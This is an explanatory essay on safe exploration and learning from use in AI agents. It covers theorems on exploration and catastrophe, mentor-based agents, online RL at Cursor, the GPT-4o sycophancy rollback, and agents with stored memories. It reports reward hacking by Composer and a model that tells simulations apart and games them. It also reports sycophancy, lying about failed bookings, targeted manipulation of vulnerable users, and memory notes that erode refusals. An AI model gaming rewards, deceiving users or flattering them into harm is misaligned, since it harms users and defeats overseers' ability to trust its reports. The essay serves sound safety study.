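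If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is sure either to be destroyed or to lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, arguing that a capable agent in the real world always has some means of destroying itself. They note that even a pen gives a person that ability. The theorem also applies to other events, such as the erasure of a customer's database.

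The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything forever. Suppose it has tried some risky command twice and never tries it a third time, although it has endless opportunities. Now imagine a second world, identical to the real one except that a third try brings maximal reward forever. Since the agent never makes that try, it has the same experience in both worlds and behaves the same way. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1. But in the second world it could reach a value of 1 at any opportunity by running the command once more, so its shortfall there never disappears. This contradicts the definition, which requires the shortfall to disappear in every computable world. The agent must therefore make a third try, and by the same argument a fourth, a fifth and so on without end. If each try has at least a chance ε of causing ruin, the probability of surviving n tries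 is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows.

The argument gives no timescale, so ruin might be billions of steps away. It also assumes that the system must eventually do as well as possible even in a world where erasing a disk for the hundredth time brings very high reward forever, which few people would demand of a real system.

An agent that simply maximises expected reward under its current beliefs does not meet this demand, and Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such an agent stops exploring. The agent can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. It initially assigns a 50% probability to that date never coming and 25% to the uncertain action already giving 1. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. Trying the uncertain action early is worthwhile, because trying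 it once has an expected value of at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the safe action.

Suppose the agent then tries at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the date never comes is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent chooses the safe option from then on. If the date was step 5,000, the agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what the alternative leads to.

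### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues also propose Mentee, an agent with a more modest goal. Mentee leaves all exploration to a mentor, which could be a human or a program that people already trust. It sometimes hands control to the mentor and learns from what happens. How often it does this depends on the expected information gain, a measure of how much it expects its beliefs about the world and the mentor to change. The rest of the time it takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

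They prove that the probability of Mentee handing over to the mentor goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Both results follow from Mentee's finite initial uncertainty. If it kept handing over at a steady rate, it would have to keep gaining information, but the amount it can gain is limited.

In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps and also did better than the mentor, which had to be safe but didn't have to be good at the task.

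Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself by generalising badly while doing what it expects to be best. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy fails this way, and it has no reason to consult anyone.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to close this gap. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent starts out treating a very low reward, −L, as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it can gain little by trying anything new and risks a large loss. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1) × p. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger the handover.

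Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimising policy will never cause an event with a short description unless a mentor has caused it first. They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. However, the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad and may never achieve results beyond its mentors' skill. The agent in the proofs also cannot be computed exactly, and it might build a successor without the handcuffs.

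### Payoffs that multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, change the score itself. At every step their agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The probability of getting through all T steps is a product:

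μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Adding up the payoffs would hide the danger. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has a total payoff of 999 out of 1,000, but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's, and require total regret to go to zero as the number of steps grows. Sublinear regret would be far too weak a requirement here, since it only means that the average regret per step goes to zero.

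The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent therefore has to learn everything from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply an answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume that answers carry over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. If the agent faces input x and takes the action that the mentor would choose for another input x′, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's action for x by at most L × (distance between x and x′), for some fixed number L. For example, if the mentor approves a configuration edit on one machine, the same edit should be almost as safe on a nearly identical machine.

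They prove that even with this assumption, an agent can't in general both ask rarely and be safe. If the fraction of steps on which it asks the mentor a question approaches zero, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. This means that in the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are two actions, 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It knows the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and must guess in the rest, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. If L is 1, each wrong guess has on average only a 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the chance of avoiding one over 450,000 wrong guesses is about 1 in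 77,000. The setup is deliberately unfavorable to the agent, and real servers have more in common with one another than these sections do.

The positive result applies when the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and that class must have a finite VC dimension or a finite Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be spread out rather than concentrated on a few hard cases. Requiring a finite Littlestone dimension restricts the class more, but the result then holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

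The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and adjusts the weights by asking the mentor at random moments. It usually acts on a policy drawn according to those weights. Before acting, it compares the current input with earlier inputs for which the mentor recommended the same action, and if none is close enough, it asks the mentor. Under these assumptions, both the total regret and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero. So an agent can learn safely from a mentor under roughly the same conditions that would let it learn if mistakes were harmless.

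In that model the agent is only trying to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that also has a job to do, in a world where its actions determine which states it can reach later. The paper's example of the difficulty is a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, no agent can do better than guess.

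Their measure of regret accounts for such traps by starting the mentor and the agent from the same state, letting each act separately, and comparing their total rewards. An agent that ends up in the bad state gets no credit for doing its best there. They prove that both the regret and the number of questions can be sublinear even with infinitely many states and no resets. The main step is to show that this regret is at most (T + 1) times the regret in the catastrophe model. If the catastrophe regret goes to zero, the lost reward grows more slowly than T.

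The guarantee is far from practical use. The bound on the number of questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. For a million steps and one dimension, this is about 32,000 questions, before constants. With ten dimensions, it is about 530,000, or more than one question for every two steps. A useful description of a server would need many more than ten dimensions. The algorithm also has to measure exactly how unfamiliar each situation is, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a major open problem in machine learning. They suggest that giving the agent initial data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

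### Agents that already know a lot

The main objection to applying these theorems to language models is that the models start with a great deal of data. A model trained on accounts of erased disks doesn't need to erase one to learn the consequences. It doesn't have to try everything, and nobody has designed it to be asymptotically optimal.

Experiments support the objection as it applies to the theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. Training reduced their regret but made them more likely than the untrained model to abandon the best option early and never return to it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have tried it again.

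Exploring little can still be unsafe, however. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options whose names suggested how good they were. It measured regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. In a farming version of the task, the model Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 when the options had random names, the same as a standard algorithm that ignores names. Its regret fell to 0.03 when the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" were accurate, and rose to 0.71 when the names of the best and worst options were swapped. The rewards in these runs had no random noise, so trying each option once would have revealed the best one.

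Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, had a regret of 1.00 in one misleading version, meaning it chose the worst option every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much harder to mislead, though its regret rose from 0.07 to 0.56 when realistic clothing names were misleading. All three models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may well do better. But the experiment shows that prior knowledge can make exploration unnecessary and can also prevent the exploration that would have corrected a mistake.

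Models also differ in how much they explore, and developers can train them to explore more. *Look Before You Leap*, which described agents acting too soon on prior knowledge, gave models up to 100 steps to explore simulated environments without a task and measured how many of the important places, objects and functions they found. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% on average, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and three small open models found between 22% and 31%. Ordinary training on tasks reduced the share found by one small model, Qwen3-4B, from 28.5% to 18.8%. Adding rewards for exploration to the training raised its task success from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when it could explore before starting the task. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to build agents that explore more than today's do, although this reward is for finding things out and not for taking risks.

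The results about unfamiliar situations don't depend on asymptotic optimality, so the objection is weaker against them. Liaw and Plaut study an agent much like a pretrained model. Its policy works well on familiar inputs and unpredictably on others, and it has no mentor to ask. For each input, the agent either acts on the policy or abstains. If it abstains, it always earns 0 and learns nothing. If it acts, it earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with the distance from familiar inputs.

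Liaw and Plaut show that an agent can achieve sublinear regret if the inputs all come from one fixed distribution. The agent acts only within a trusted region around what it knows, and abstains there too once the evidence shows that acting does harm. If every input is very far from what the agent knows, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret, because a single attempt might be catastrophic, while never attempting anything might waste an opportunity at every step. The agent's prior knowledge doesn't help, because it gives no information about inputs that far away.

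The theorems therefore still apply wherever an agent can learn more only by acting. A language model faces far fewer such situations than an agent that starts from nothing. For example, when the server agent considers an untried configuration edit, it may know the file format and the usual effects of the setting from its training. It can't know from training that a colleague's script on this machine reacts to the edit by overwriting the database. It may be able to find out safely, by reading the script or trying the edit on a copy. The dangerous trials are those that remain after the agent has done all the harmless checking it can.

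Prior knowledge can also make those remaining trials much less dangerous. In the survival calculation, if it reduces the chance of ruin per trial from 10% to 0.01% and the agent still explores with probability 1/t, the agent's chance of surviving a million steps rises from 24% to 99.86%. That chance still approaches zero as the number of steps grows, but too slowly to matter for a single agent. The small risk per trial does matter when many copies of the agent are at work. If 10,000 of them each run for a million steps on separate servers, they will permanently damage about 14 servers on average.

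The positive results also depend on what the agent learns from. In both models with a mentor, Plaut and colleagues let the agent learn only from the mentor's answers, not from how its own actions turned out. Such an agent could not conclude from one quick repair that skipping the backup is a good idea. The guarantees don't cover an agent that learns from outcomes, such as one that stores whatever worked or trains on whatever pleased its users.

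## Learning from users' reactions

In online reinforcement learning, a developer repeatedly serves a model to real users, scores their reactions and trains the next version on those scores. The users are part of the environment, so the model learns by trying out responses on them.

The code editor Cursor has run two systems of this kind: an autocomplete feature called Tab and a coding agent called Composer. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). The accounts of both systems predate the sale.

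### A score for every suggestion

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor's Tab model predicts their next edit. It may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer wants, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a competitor, GitHub Copilot, handled this with a separate small model that hid suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions.

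It did so with a policy gradient method. The policy acts partly at random, the developer scores each result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The formula is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) × ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward the model earns with them. π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, which for Tab is the state of the user's code. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log π_θ(a | s), is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. The reward R sets how far to move the weights, and a negative reward reverses the direction. E is the average over the situations that arise and the actions the policy takes in them.

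This average has to come from the policy being trained. Once an update changes the weights, the data already collected show how users reacted to the old policy's suggestions, but the formula requires their reactions to the new policy's suggestions. Developers can reweight slightly old data to compensate, but this becomes less reliable as the two policies diverge. To get fresh data, Cursor has to deploy the new policy and record how users react.

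In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model should show nothing. At 25%, showing the suggestion and showing nothing have the same expected reward. A policy that maximises this reward will behave as though it applied that threshold, so nobody has to program the threshold into Tab or ask the model to estimate the chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

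According to Jackson and colleagues, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and each round of releasing a new version and gathering users' reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In September 2025 Cursor announced a Tab model trained this way that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 on the same work, and users would still accept about 30 but reject 49 instead of 70.

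Tab meets all three conditions for exploration and, as usual, gets no feedback on the actions it doesn't take. It earns 0 for showing nothing, whether or not the user would have welcomed a suggestion. If Tab wrongly learned to show nothing in some type of file, only an occasional random suggestion there could correct the error.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer reads and edits files, searches the web and runs commands. Its main training takes place in simulation. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), each trial runs in its own virtual machine, and a proxy controls internet access to limit effects outside the machine.

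Cursor added training on real use because its simulations leave out the most important part, the programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. The simulated computer isn't perfect either. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano said that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and tries tricks in the fake one to get a better reward.

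A cycle begins when software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Daily Dose of DS, an online course that dates the method to March 2026, gives the examples of keeping an edit and sending a dissatisfied follow-up message. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs regression tests to check whether the new version is worse at anything the old one could do. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours.

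One of the test suites is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its tasks require large changes from short instructions, with a median of 181 lines of code changed and a median description length of 390 characters. Other tests in the technical report cover ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions the agent should answer without editing code.

Developers can therefore train a model online and still test it before release. But a five-hour cycle mostly limits them to automatic tests for problems they have already anticipated, and even those can miss rare bad habits. A suite of 1,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of missing a habit that appears in one task in 10,000. Cassano's remark also raises doubts about CursorBench, which Cursor runs on the same platform as its simulated training. A model that behaves differently in a simulation may also behave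 differently in the test.

Cursor also ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product at the same time. Training Composer 1.5 on real use increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, but gains from a few cycles could add up in a system that can release several checkpoints a day.

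### Two ways to avoid a bad score

During this training, Composer twice found a way to avoid low rewards without doing better work. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who designed the scoring did not want.

The first case involved tool calls, the structured commands with which an agent reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that the failure never counted against it. An invented example shows why this worked. Success scores 1 and failure scores −1, and Composer solves one task 90% of the time and another 20% of the time.

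| What Composer does | Easy task (90% success) | Hard task (20% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Breaks a tool call, and Cursor discards the example | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks a tool call, and Cursor counts it as a failure | −1 | −1 |

A discarded example adds nothing to the average in the policy gradient formula, so it has the same effect as a reward of 0. An honest attempt is still better on the easy task, but on the hard one a broken call's 0 is better than an honest attempt's −0.6. Broken calls could spread without ever earning a positive reward, because training made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so something else had to become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, which in this table makes an honest attempt the better choice for both tasks.

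The other hack was harder to see. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward over code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so any single question might look like good behaviour. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without intervention the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

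Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which encourages it to hold back suggestions when the outcome is doubtful. This works as intended, because the user didn't ask for a suggestion and loses little by not getting one. But a Composer user has asked for a piece of work, so the same incentive makes the agent less useful.

### Do users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users, because the model can exploit every part of the process from data collection to scoring. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't. Each attempted hack then "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

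The argument fits the two hacks described, since both left users without the edit they had asked for. But developers can catch somewhat more in simulation than it implies. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and instead recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Automatic monitoring tools found this without any users.

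More importantly, the argument assumes that users notice the harm and that their reactions lower the reward. In the earlier choice between repairing a failing test and deleting it, suppose that only 2 users in 100 look closely enough to object to the deletion. If a kept edit earns 1 and a rejected one earns −1, deletion earns an average of 0.96, while an honest repair that 90 users in 100 keep earns 0.8. Training therefore favors deletion, and the next version deletes more tests. The two users' objections would help only if someone at the company read them as bug reports.

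Some harms produce no complaints. An edit with a security hole may stay in the code for years, and until someone finds the hole, the edit counts as a success on the measure that rose 2.28% in Cursor's A/B test. The hole may also harm people who never use Cursor, such as customers whose data is leaked. Sometimes users like the harmful behaviour, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o rollback

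On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating it, which ChatGPT supplied.

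OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update partly to users' ratings. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

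Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions outweighed the test results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

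The A/B test was a poor safeguard here because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings produces flattery, and a test that counts their ratings then shows an improvement. Cursor's A/B measures have a similar weakness if, as Daily Dose of DS suggests, Cursor also trains Composer on kept edits and dissatisfied messages.

OpenAI reversed the update in two stages. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the bad behaviour the model had learned, but it didn't undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

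OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with its own round of training, testing and a decision to release. The episode therefore belongs with the quarterly release trained on old logs, not with continuous online training. (Cursor has also used this slower route, and reports that Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents.) This makes the episode evidence about harm from the lesson a model learns. It is rather worrying evidence, because the process failed to stop the lesson despite allowing much more time for human judgement than a five-hour cycle does. In the about five days between the start of the release and the end of the rollback, a system on Cursor's schedule could release 24 checkpoints, each trained on reactions to the last.

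### Simulated users and real hearts

Half a year earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested this danger on users simulated by other language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, talk to the simulated users. They then trained the model on the users' positive or negative feedback and repeated the process with the new version. The roughly 128,000 starting conversations covered therapy-like talks, bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

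The researchers first assumed that all users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement, and to agree with political views, however extreme. The mechanism is clearest in the booking task, where the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The training method relied only on random variation in the model's answers to find such behaviour, which users' feedback then reinforced.

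Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users gameable. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else suitable answers. This would barely show in aggregate figures. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 are gameable, and the share of them giving a thumbs-up rises from 20% to 95%. The 15 extra thumbs-ups raise the overall approval rate by 1.5 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

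Standard tests didn't reveal it either. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and in the 2% case the difference disappeared. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

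These experiments used small models that are now old, but larger ones of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results. The main limitation is that the users were simulated. The researchers instructed them to reward bad behaviour, so the study can't measure how many real people would. It shows what this kind of training can do if such people exist.

Later work at Meta tested a version of the method on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the Love reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They trained a separate network, called a reward model, to predict how likely a message is to receive a heart. They then trained the chatbot on a weighted mix of that prediction and scores for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts. Giving the prediction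 a small weight increased Love reactions by 9.7%, and tripling that weight increased them by 28%.

The larger gain came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score, compared with 4% for the smaller one. It also came with a rise in the share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye", from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye in reply after reply to a user who hadn't asked to leave. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

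That harm is mild compared with encouraging drug use, and Han and colleagues didn't report the kind of manipulation seen in the simulations. They trained with a separate safety score and ran only one round with each version, so the two results are compatible. More troubling, their reward model sometimes marked down proper refusals of harmful requests and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

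Very few users produced the signal. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 280 extra hearts per million messages. Hearts were most common in areas such as companionship and personal writing, but everyone uses the model trained on them, including people who want a correct answer about their medicine.

### What a failed trial costs

Rejecting a completion takes a moment of the programmer's attention. If a million rejected suggestions waste one second each, that adds up to about 278 hours, but nobody loses anything permanently and the next suggestion starts from the same code. This is close to standard theory's assumption that mistakes are recoverable. For Tab, the more serious failure is probably an accepted suggestion with a subtle error, which counts as a success in training.

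A user may spend an afternoon looking for the fault in a bad edit from Composer, though most programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can go back to one. But an agent that can run commands on a user's machine can delete things that no version history covers, as another coding agent did at PocketOS in nine seconds.

Composer currently receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They expect feedback on these tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user judges a finished piece of work. In January 2026, Cursor described experiments with coding agents that ran on their own for weeks.

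The user's verdict may well be clearer, but it is harder to attribute to particular steps. If one reward covers a whole task, R in the policy gradient formula is the same for every action in the task. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps to move a database, skips the backup at step 40, and succeeds. A positive reward then makes all 300 steps more likely, including the skipped backup. Cursor's account of Composer 2.5 describes this difficulty in simulated training, where one bad tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward.

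Its remedy was to attach feedback to the faulty step. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, the training program inserted a hint at that point listing the available tools, checked how the hint changed the model's choice, and trained the model to choose that way without the hint. This works well when the faulty step returns an error. Skipping a backup produces no error, so someone has to know already that skipping it was a mistake.

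Late feedback also lets failed trials accumulate. If users start 1,000 tasks an hour and the first reactions arrive after an hour, about 1,000 tasks will have started before the developer can learn anything. With an eight-hour delay, the number rises to about 8,000. If a task is unattended, no one is watching to stop a bad command.

### One policy, many users

A bad habit learned by a shared model affects every user who brings it the same kind of problem, while a programmer's bad habit affects only the projects that programmer works on. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests in one cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. If all users had the same version, a bad habit that shows up in one request in a million would appear about 25 to 33 times before the next checkpoint could correct it. That hardly matters for autocomplete, but an agent with the same request volume and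 error rate could wrongly delete files just as many times.

Sharing a policy changes the pattern of harm even if the average stays the same. If 1,000 companies each use a separately trained agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of learning to skip backups, about 10 companies will have the problem. If they all share one agent with the same 1% chance, the expected number is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that no company has the problem and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. They could then all lose data in the same week, with no unaffected company to warn them.

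On the other hand, a widespread mistake is easier to spot, and one correction reaches everybody. Cursor detected the fall in Composer's editing because it was tracking the rate across many users, and a single change to the reward stabilised the rate. Such monitoring works less well when a policy behaves badly only with a small group of users, as one did in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

Cursor has also been exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations or kinds of work. A version that learned from one company's reactions would confine its mistakes to that company. It would also have far fewer reactions to learn from, so a rare but serious mistake might go unnoticed for longer.

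## Agents that store memories of past tasks

An agent can also learn from use without training, by storing text, skills or tools from past tasks in a persistent memory and reading them in later sessions. This can make the agent much better at recurring work, but it can also make it less careful, even when every task it learned from was harmless.

### The memory loop

Suppose the server agent has just fixed a hung web service. Learning from the repair takes six steps:

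1. The agent works on the task, and its software records each command and result.
2. Feedback arrives, such as a test result, a customer's rating or an engineer's correction.
3. The model reads the record and the feedback and distils them into a short note, such as "when the service hangs, edit the configuration file".
4. The software adds the note to a store, which may already hold thousands of others.
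5. When a new task arrives, the agent searches the store for notes on similar situations.
6. The model receives the task together with the notes it has found, and acts again.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the last step as

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new task, M(x) is the handful of notes retrieved from the store M, and y is what the agent does. The weights θ never change. The agent behaves differently because the retrieved notes change its input.

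The loop can still reinforce behaviour much as training does, because the next prompt contains a note recommending whatever worked. Suppose the server agent randomly skips the backup in 1% of repairs. It then has a 63% chance of skipping it at least once in 100 repairs, and a 95% chance in 300. If that repair goes well and the agent stores the shortcut as a time-saver, skipping the backup may become its usual practice, with each further success adding another note in favour.

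In the third step, the model can draw a bad lesson from a sound experience, because it has to work out why the repair went well, often from a single example. "This machine didn't need a backup" and "repairs don't need backups" both fit that example, but the second is dangerous to apply to the next server.

### How much memory helps

*Learning on the Job* tested the loop on 97 requests from bank customers played by another model. The agent had to find the bank's rules among about 700 documents, and it succeeded only if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. It tried each request four times. After a failure, the version with memory received the correct sequence of actions and turned it into a rule for that kind of situation. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.8% of attempts without memory and 39.7% with it.

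The agent with memory improved across attempts, solving 26 requests on the first and 48 on the fourth, while the version without memory started at 22 and stayed roughly level. Less informative feedback also helped. Mistral Large, a weaker model, improved from 6.4% to 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it received corrections.

The conditions were favourable, since the feedback was always right and the same requests came back. Each version ran only once, and The Memory Company, which published the study, also makes the memory system it tested. But other work supports the general finding. *Hippo* (2026) reports gains from memory even with GPT-5.6, although when notes accumulated without consolidation, performance eventually fell below that of an agent with no memory.

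The bank agent failed 71 first attempts with memory and 75 without, so memory did not make those attempts more dangerous. In a real bank, customers would have suffered from the mistakes either way. The risk comes from how the agent applies the lessons it stores. *Learning on the Job* acknowledges that a rule general enough to help in a new conversation can also be wrong for one that only looks similar.

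### Harmless tasks and fewer refusals

Notes from harmless work can weaken an agent's refusals. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B repair real software faults for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. They tested it on 160 requests for malicious code before the repairs, and again afterwards with the strategies in its prompt. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its later responses were neither refusals nor harmful completions.

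Nobody wrote these strategies by hand, and repairing software in a test environment hurt no one, so any harm would come from what the agent learned. That result came from one agent using one model, but Zhao and colleagues found the same tendency in seven models. Their agents collected notes from harmless web and household tasks in simulators, then received harmful requests in three sets of safety tests. The share of harmful requests the agents carried out rose by 2 to 14 percentage points in all 21 combinations of model and test.

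A longer prompt can also make a model perform worse, whatever the prompt contains. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful browser requests that five of the models carried out.

| Model | Before learning | With notes from harmless tasks | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
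| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra instructions had little effect, so the content of the notes must be responsible. Zhao and colleagues explain that the notes record how to complete tasks and almost never when to stop. A note on lighting a stove helps the agent cook, but it also makes the agent more likely to light the stove when someone asks it to start a fire. Retrieving more notes at a time made GPT-4o less safe, although each note was harmless.

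Not all of the increase comes from a loss of caution. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cases on the household tests, but only 9% on the browser tests, the notes had mainly helped it produce output in a valid format. In those cases, the agent may have been willing to do the harmful task all along but failed at it without the notes.

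Storing refusals as well as successes reduced the damage, but the agents also refused harmless requests more often. They seem to have learned a general tendency to act or refuse, more than how to tell which requests are dangerous.

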